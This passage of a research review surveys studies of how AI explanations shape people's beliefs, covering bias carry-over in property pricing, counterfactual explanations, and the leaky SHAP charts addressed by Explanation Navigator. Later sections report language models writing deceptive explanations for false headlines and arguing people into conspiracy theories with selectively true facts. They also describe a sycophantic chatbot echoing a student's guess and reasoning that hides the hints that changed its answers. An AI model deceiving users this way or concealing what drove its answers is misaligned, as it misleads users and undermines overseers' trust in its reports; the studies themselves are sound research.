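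In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), 377 participants moved at least as far towards an AI's recommendation when it contradicted them more strongly. This appears to conflict with Bauer and colleagues' result, but the two can both be true, because Bauer and colleagues measured the share of the distance people moved, and people who disagree more have further to move. For example, someone who goes 30% of the way from 90% to 0% moves 27 points, while someone who goes 47% of the way from 10% to 0% moves less than five.

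Selective learning could also make users' beliefs diverge. Bauer and colleagues imagine recruiters whose AI sometimes counts being female against an applicant. Recruiters who already think women are less productive would accept these explanations and become more biased, while their colleagues would mostly ignore them. In the lending game, a belief could strengthen and persist within a session of about 27 minutes, but neither experiment followed people long enough to show whether such beliefs build up over months of use.

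### A flat in another city

The experts' last task was to price one flat in Chemnitz, a mid-sized city in eastern Germany, without any help. The AI had learned nothing about Chemnitz, where different facts matter most to prices. Even so, what the experts had seen about Frankfurt and Cologne affected their estimates:

| What experts had seen | Few Green voters | Many Green voters |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | €4,752 | €5,231 |
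| Predictions only | €5,141 | €4,600 |
| Predictions and explanations | €3,140 | €6,092 |

This result came mainly from the experts who had changed their beliefs about Green voters the most, which supports the idea that a learned belief carried over. But the size of the effect is doubtful. The gap between districts with many and few Green voters was about €1,265 in the explanations, while the gap in the experts' Chemnitz prices was €2,952, more than twice as large. Each expert priced only one Chemnitz flat, so each average in the bottom row probably comes from about 20 people. The increase for districts with many Green voters was also only weakly significant (p < 0.1).

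The carry-over did not make the estimates measurably less accurate either, as the three groups did not differ significantly in how far their estimates were from the real asking prices.

### What predicts and what causes

Flats may be more expensive where more residents vote Green because Green voters tend to live in desirable districts. If so, persuading residents to vote Green would not make a flat more valuable. An AI can make good predictions from such a pattern, and an explanation can report it accurately, even if the relationship is not causal.

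Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested whether people confuse what would change an AI's prediction with what would change the real outcome. They used *counterfactual explanations*, which describe a change that would have led to a different prediction. In their first experiment, 93 people considered how a friend called Tom might raise his salary. Some read that an AI had predicted he earned less than £30,000. Others also read, for each of nine factors, that the AI would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had it. The factors included an advanced degree, an office plant and a rented penthouse.

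Participants rated how strongly they expected people with each factor to earn more, and how strongly they would recommend it to Tom as a way to raise his salary. Compared with the prediction alone, the explanations did not detectably change what people thought predicted a high salary, but they made people more willing to recommend acting on those factors. This effect was fairly small, and a second experiment with 271 people replicated it.

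The second experiment also tested a short note explaining that AI systems learn correlations, and that a factor correlated with a high salary may not cause it. People who read the note with the explanations recommended the factors less (p = 0.01), about as much as people who had seen only the prediction. The wording "if Tom had" may suggest a cause more strongly than a coloured bar does, so the result may not fully apply to LIME or SHAP.

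### Treating one case as a general rule

People also draw conclusions that an explanation cannot support. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without machine learning training about an AI that scored applications for a higher credit limit. The interviewees saw a SHAP chart, a counterfactual explanation and a set of curves for the same applicant. Each curve showed how the applicant's score would change if one fact changed and the rest stayed the same.

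The interviewees usually read the screen correctly. But all nine assumed that one applicant's curves would hold for others, and that the shape of a fact's curve indicated how much that fact had mattered to the current score. Four assumed that a fact's bar in the SHAP chart also showed how the score would change if that fact increased.

This last assumption can fail. Suppose the AI gives its highest scores to people who have had four loans, and lower scores to people with fewer or more. Someone with eight loans and someone with none could both have a negative bar for loans, but another loan would raise only the second person's score.

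Xuan and colleagues call such explanations *leaky*, because reading them correctly depends on details they hide. Showing all three explanations together did not reliably correct the interviewees' misreadings. Some used a second explanation to confirm their misreading of the first. A chatbot that answered questions by supplying a suitable explanation also left many misreadings uncorrected, because it never pointed out what was wrong with the original inference.

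### A chatbot that explains the limits

As a remedy, Xuan and colleagues propose Explanation Navigator, a chatbot that checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer the user's question. If it can't, the chatbot explains why and supplies one that can. For example, a user looking at one applicant's curves might ask which fact mattered most. The chatbot would explain that the curves show how the score responds to changes, then display a chart of each fact's contribution.

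The researchers tested the chatbot online with 316 people. One group saw explanations with a brief note on what the explanations showed. A second group used a limited chatbot that explained why an inference was unsupported but offered no further explanation, and a third used the full version. People with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each of two sample applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without a chatbot. The right answer to six of the ten was "cannot tell from this explanation".

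| Explanation | Note only | Limited chatbot | Full chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

The table shows how often people recognised that they could not tell. For both kinds of explanation, people who had used the full chatbot also did about 13 percentage points better than people with only the note on the questions that the explanation could answer. If they had simply become more cautious and more often answered that they could not tell, they should have done worse on those questions.

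Some of the gain over the first group may come from practice, since people with a chatbot spent about six minutes longer on the study. The full version's advantage over the limited one is better evidence, because those two groups spent similar amounts of time. But the online study left out the ordinary chatbot from the interviews, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from the extra explanations alone.

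Even minutes after using the full chatbot, people drew unsupported conclusions on more than a third of the unanswerable questions. The test also measured only what they thought an explanation could show. Researchers could add the chatbot to the lending game to test whether it also stops people from rejecting competitive borrowers who are likely to repay.

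## Explanations written by language models

The explanations in the lending and property experiments described predictions an AI had actually made. A language model can write a fluent reason for either side of almost any question without basing it on such a prediction. It can therefore produce a *deceptive explanation*, which makes a false claim look true or a true claim look false. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested how much more a wrong answer misleads people when it comes with such an explanation.

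In a preregistered experiment, 589 people in the United States each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw an AI's verdict and could change their rating. About half the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only "This is true" or "This is false", while the others also saw a reason.

For the preprint *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3 complete both "This is TRUE because" and "This is FALSE because" for headlines, then checked and filtered the results. One false headline was about Planned Parenthood, an American provider of reproductive health care, announcing an "Abort-a-Palooza". The honest explanation was that the organisation had mentioned no such event, while the deceptive one described a nationwide bus tour for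 a campaign called "Abortion Without Apology".

The preprint reports 1,192 participants and 23,840 ratings because it also counts people who judged trivia statements. The published paper's main figures are the 589 people who judged headlines and their 11,780 ratings. Its regression results imply these average ratings after the verdict:

| AI's verdict | True headlines | False headlines |
|---|---|---|
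| Right, no reason given | 3.62 | 1.68 |
| Right, with an honest explanation | 3.77 | 1.61 |
| Wrong, no reason given | 2.61 | 2.39 |
| Wrong, with a deceptive explanation | 2.36 | 2.64 |

Most of the effect came from the wrong verdict itself. Compared with a right verdict, it lowered belief in true headlines by about 1.0 point and raised belief in false ones by 0.7. A deceptive explanation increased each effect by roughly 0.25 points. Together, these effects made false headlines more believable, on average, than true ones.

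Danry and colleagues report larger drops in belief for true headlines, 1.72 points from the wrong verdict and a further 0.72 from the explanation. These figures overstate the fall because they measure how much the effect differed between true and false headlines.

### Deceptive against honest explanations

Danry and colleagues had not preregistered the comparison in their paper's title, which is between deceptive and honest explanations. Headline ratings moved by 0.39 points on average after an honest explanation and by 0.68 after a deceptive one. The researchers suggest that deceptive explanations may be more novel or emotional.

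Deceptive explanations may also have had more room to change people's ratings. If someone rates a true headline at 3.5 on a 1-to-5 scale, an honest explanation can raise the rating by at most 1.5 points, while a deceptive one can lower it by up to 2.5.

On trivia statements, deceptive explanations did not significantly add to the effect of a wrong verdict. The wrong verdict alone had a larger effect on trivia than on headlines, perhaps because people had fewer opinions of their own about the trivia. At least one trivia item also looks faulty. The preprint lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true and treats an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange.

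### Logic and prior knowledge

Danry and colleagues call an explanation logically valid if its truth would guarantee that the verdict is right. The bus tour explanation seems to fail this test, since an organisation can run a bus tour without holding an "Abort-a-Palooza". People believed false headlines less when the deceptive explanation was invalid than when it was valid (p = 0.02), by about 0.23 points according to the published figures. For true headlines, validity made no detectable difference.

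Some participants may have noticed the missing link. But each headline had only one deceptive explanation, so the valid and invalid explanations accompanied different headlines, and some false headlines are easier to believe than others. The table for this analysis also lists all 11,780 ratings, although the researchers say the analysis included only people who saw explanations.

They recommend teaching people to spot faulty logic. That would help with the bus tour example, but not with an invented press release announcing the event, because the conclusion would follow logically from the false premise.

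People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were not detectably better at resisting deceptive explanations. People who trusted the AI more followed its wrong verdicts more often, whether or not the AI explained them.

In Danry and colleagues' regression, people who rated their own knowledge higher believed false headlines slightly less under every kind of feedback, but the difference almost disappeared when they saw a deceptive explanation. This supports a weaker conclusion than the one Danry and colleagues suggest, which is that people who consider themselves knowledgeable may be more susceptible to deceptive explanations. Participants rated their knowledge after reading the AI's feedback, so a convincing explanation could have made them feel better informed.

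### Arguing for conspiracy theories

The headline experiment measured belief right after a single short explanation. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) used whole conversations and then tried to undo their effect on belief. Across three preregistered experiments, 2,724 Americans described a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people whose initial rating was between 25 and 75.

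Each person then exchanged up to ten messages with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was instructed to argue for or against the theory. The first experiment used a version with almost all its safeguards removed, and the second used the standard model. The third also used the standard model, but instructed it to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

| Experiment | Version of GPT-4o | People | Change when it argued for | Change when it argued against |
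|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.7 | −12.1 |
| 2 | Standard | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| 3 | Standard, told to be accurate | 818 | +4.8 | −11.2 |

In the first two experiments, the model was about as good at promoting a theory as at debunking it. One participant's belief that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99. But debunking produced very large changes more often. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 8% of those who heard arguments for it.

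The instruction to be accurate worked partly by stopping the model from promoting the theory it was assigned. This happened in about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote one, often because the model began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14 points in the conversations where this happened.

In the rest, judging by the averages, belief still rose by about 8 points, roughly two-thirds of the rise with the standard model. Costello and colleagues call this a 67% reduction, but 67% looks like the share of the effect that remained. In the third experiment, an automated fact-checker rated the model's claims 90 out of 100 for accuracy on average when the model argued for a theory and 91 when it argued against one. A model can therefore mislead people by choosing true facts and leaving out their context, and a user who checked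 each fact would find little wrong.

### Correcting the belief

Everyone who had heard arguments for a theory then received a correction. They read a notice that the AI might have misled them and had to answer questions to show they understood. In a second conversation, the AI then went through the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 17.7 points, to slightly below its starting level. In the second, it also fell below its starting level.

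The correction reduced people's belief at that point by a little over a quarter, compared with just over a fifth for an ordinary debunking conversation. So a belief that a chatbot had just strengthened was no harder to weaken than one people already held, at least within the same session.

It is unknown how long the belief would have lasted without correction, because the researchers, for good ethical reasons, corrected every group immediately. The notice may also have accounted for much of the correction's effect, since it told people outright that the earlier AI had made false statements. Someone misled by a chatbot at home gets no such notice and may have no reason to start a second conversation.

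### Misled users who trust AI more

Before the correction, participants rated their general trust in AI on a seven-point scale. In the first experiment, trust rose by 0.51 points among people who had heard arguments for their theory and by 0.37 among those who had heard arguments against it (p = 0.006). The difference was similar in the second experiment. Participants also rated the model that promoted the theory higher for its arguments, for telling them something new and for being collaborative.

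Costello and colleagues point out that participants had chosen theories they found partly credible. A chatbot that argued for the theory was therefore supporting their judgement, while one that argued against it was challenging it. Participants trusted the chatbot that argued for the theory slightly more, which counts against the hope that misleading systems will lose their users' trust.

A study the next month found that trust could fall. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, gave 205 people 40 questions on subjects from medicine to law. Each question came with an AI's answer and an explanation by Meta's Llama 3.3. Thirty of the answers were wrong, and the explanations defended them. For each answer, participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and chose the main basis for their rating.

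People based about 65% of their trust ratings on the explanation. Among these ratings, wrong answers averaged 4.53 and right answers 4.59, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When people relied on their own knowledge instead, wrong answers averaged 4.47 and right answers 5.76. People trusted wrong answers less on easy questions, where they could more often judge for themselves. On hard questions, they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones.

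Fan and colleagues also compared explanation styles and found that the most persuasive explanations resembled expert writing, with citations or statistics and a neutral tone. Their ranking of particular combinations is less certain because the study had about 8,200 ratings across 126 combinations, and each combination averaged only about 16 ratings of right answers for comparison.

Average trust declined gradually during the session, from about 4.9 to 4.5. It was also lower after a run of wrong answers that the participant had "detected". Trust in the next answer averaged 4.1 after one detected error and close to 2.0 after ten in a row. The length of the run had a moderate negative correlation with later trust (−0.28).

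This correlation is weak evidence that detecting errors reduced anyone's trust. Fan and colleagues counted an error as detected if a person gave a wrong answer a trust rating of 1 to 3, without asking whether they had spotted a mistake. A participant who distrusts everything will therefore have long runs of "detections" followed by more low ratings, while a trusting participant will have only short runs. The average rating after ten detections would then be low even if nobody's trust had changed. Comparing each person's ratings with their own earlier ratings would be a better test. Fan and colleagues' analysis of the whole session, which did allow for differences between people, found a much slower decline, about 0.005 points per question.

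### How detection could reconcile the results

The two studies are consistent if misleading explanations reduce trust in an AI only when people notice that they are misleading. Participants in the conspiracy experiments had picked subjects they were unsure about, and nobody told them that anything was wrong until the correction. By contrast, some participants in the question study knew enough to reject a wrong answer, and may have trusted the AI less because of it.

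*Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of flawed written reasoning, supports this account. People who agreed with a model's answer trusted it more and noticed fewer of the flaws in its reasoning. Agreeing may make people less watchful, but missing a flaw may also lead them to agree.

The studies also measured different kinds of trust, which explains much of their apparent conflict. The conspiracy experiments asked about AI in general, while the falling ratings in the question study were for single answers. When Fan and colleagues asked about AI in general before and after the session, most people's opinions had not changed. About 10% went from "somewhat trust" to "neutral", and about 11% went the other way.

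Researchers could test directly whether noticing errors lowers trust by showing all participants the same misleading explanations and then giving half of them the right answers. If it does, trust should fall mainly in that half.

### Reasoning that leaves out the cause

Explanations can also mislead when nobody has asked the model to deceive. Many language models now write out step-by-step reasoning before they answer, which users may naturally read as a record of how the model reached its answer. Researchers call such reasoning *faithful* if it mentions what influenced the answer.

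In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested this on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. He gave them 498 multiple-choice questions and planted hints, such as a user's opinion or a clue in the question's metadata, that pointed to a particular answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, he checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint.

The rate at which models acknowledged hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The models acknowledged hints based on a user's opinion only 53.9% of the time. According to Young, an earlier test by Chen and colleagues found rates of 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

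A chatbot could easily mislead the engineering student by adopting the student's opinion without acknowledging it. Suppose the student asks about the bar in the truss and adds, "I think it carries some force." The chatbot would have answered correctly without this remark, but instead it agrees and supports its answer with several lines of statics. The student takes this as independent confirmation, when the chatbot has only repeated the student's guess and added reasons for it.

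Users often see even less than the reasoning contains. Using a keyword search, Young found that models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning but only 28.6% of their visible answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) analysed 10,506 answers that had followed a misleading hint and found that the reasoning and the answer diverged in 55.4% of cases. The rate was 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B and 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash, the model that supplied the wrong answers in the film experiments.

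All these rates depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. A keyword search can count a passing mention of a hint, even without a statement that the model used it. Young notes that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Planted hints are also more obvious than most influences in an ordinary conversation, so these rates do not measure how often everyday explanations omit the real cause of an answer.

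### Which steps mattered?

Readers may misjudge what a model's reasoning did even when they can read all of it. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested 80 people with university degrees on reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had written for simple maths problems.

The researchers deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write the next sentence again. If the meaning of the next sentence changed, they counted the deleted sentence as a cause. Participants then saw four earlier sentences and, as a hint, the beginning of the new sentence. They tried to pick out the one earlier sentence that was a cause.

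On average, participants got 29% of the 50 questions right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Nobody got more than 48%. Neither taking more time nor having experience with AI helped. On half of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, but that choice was right only 40% of the time.

One problem concerned James, who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The sentence to explain was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," although the earlier sentence that gives the length of each sprint is an obvious choice.

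This example also shows a weakness in the test. The problem gives the length of a sprint, so the model could still read it there after the researchers deleted the sentence that repeated it. When either of two sources is enough, deleting one doesn't change the answer, so the test would count neither as a cause, even if the model used both. Levy and colleagues therefore showed that people are poor at predicting the effect of deleting a sentence, which is a narrower finding than showing that they completely misunderstand the reasoning.

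When people use a model's written reasoning to find the source of an error, the sentence that looks responsible may not have caused it. They may also struggle to identify a likely sentence at all. Participants interviewed for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) found long reasoning repetitive and hard to follow, and they concentrated on different parts of it.

### Longer explanations

A long explanation can impress people who cannot judge its content. *What large language models know and what people think they know*, by Mark Steyvers and colleagues, tested this with 179 of its 301 participants. Each saw answers to 40 questions, all given by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Some answers came with a long explanation, typically 64 to 115 words depending on the model, some with a short one of 24 to 34 words, and some with only a phrase such as "I am sure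 that the answer is [A]".

People were more confident in an answer with a short explanation than in one with no explanation, and more confident still when the explanation was long. But the longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a person rated a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one was 54% with long explanations and 57% with no explanation. Guessing would give 50%.

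Both figures are low partly because the researchers varied how sure the model sounded regardless of its actual confidence, which gave people a false clue on many questions. With the models' ordinary explanations, the figure was about 59% or 60%. For the models' internal confidence it was 75% to 78%, so that confidence contained information about likely errors that the explanations left out.

Most participants could not make up for this with their own knowledge. When they also had to answer multiple-choice questions themselves, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time.

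The remedy described earlier, matching the wording to the model's internal confidence, did not make people's own answers more accurate. Learning that an answer is probably wrong does not tell people which answer is right, although outside the laboratory it might persuade them to look it up.

### Arguments on both sides

A model that can argue for either side can also present both at once. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared these two-sided explanations with other kinds. Participants who had finished high school judged an AI's answers to eight problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

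There were about 25 people in each of five groups. One saw only the answer. The others also saw the model's full reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it. The published figures imply the following results:

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 53.8% |
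| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Summary of reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56.2% |
| Argument for | 75% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments make people accept both right and wrong answers, and that only arguments on both sides improve people's judgement. The table only partly supports this. Full reasoning mainly increased acceptance of right answers, and people who saw it judged as well overall as those who saw both sides.

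People who saw both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, which matters most where a wrong answer could do serious harm. But their rate was only six points lower than the answer-only group's. Each percentage is based on only about 100 judgements, so a gap of less than about 14 points between two groups could be due to chance.
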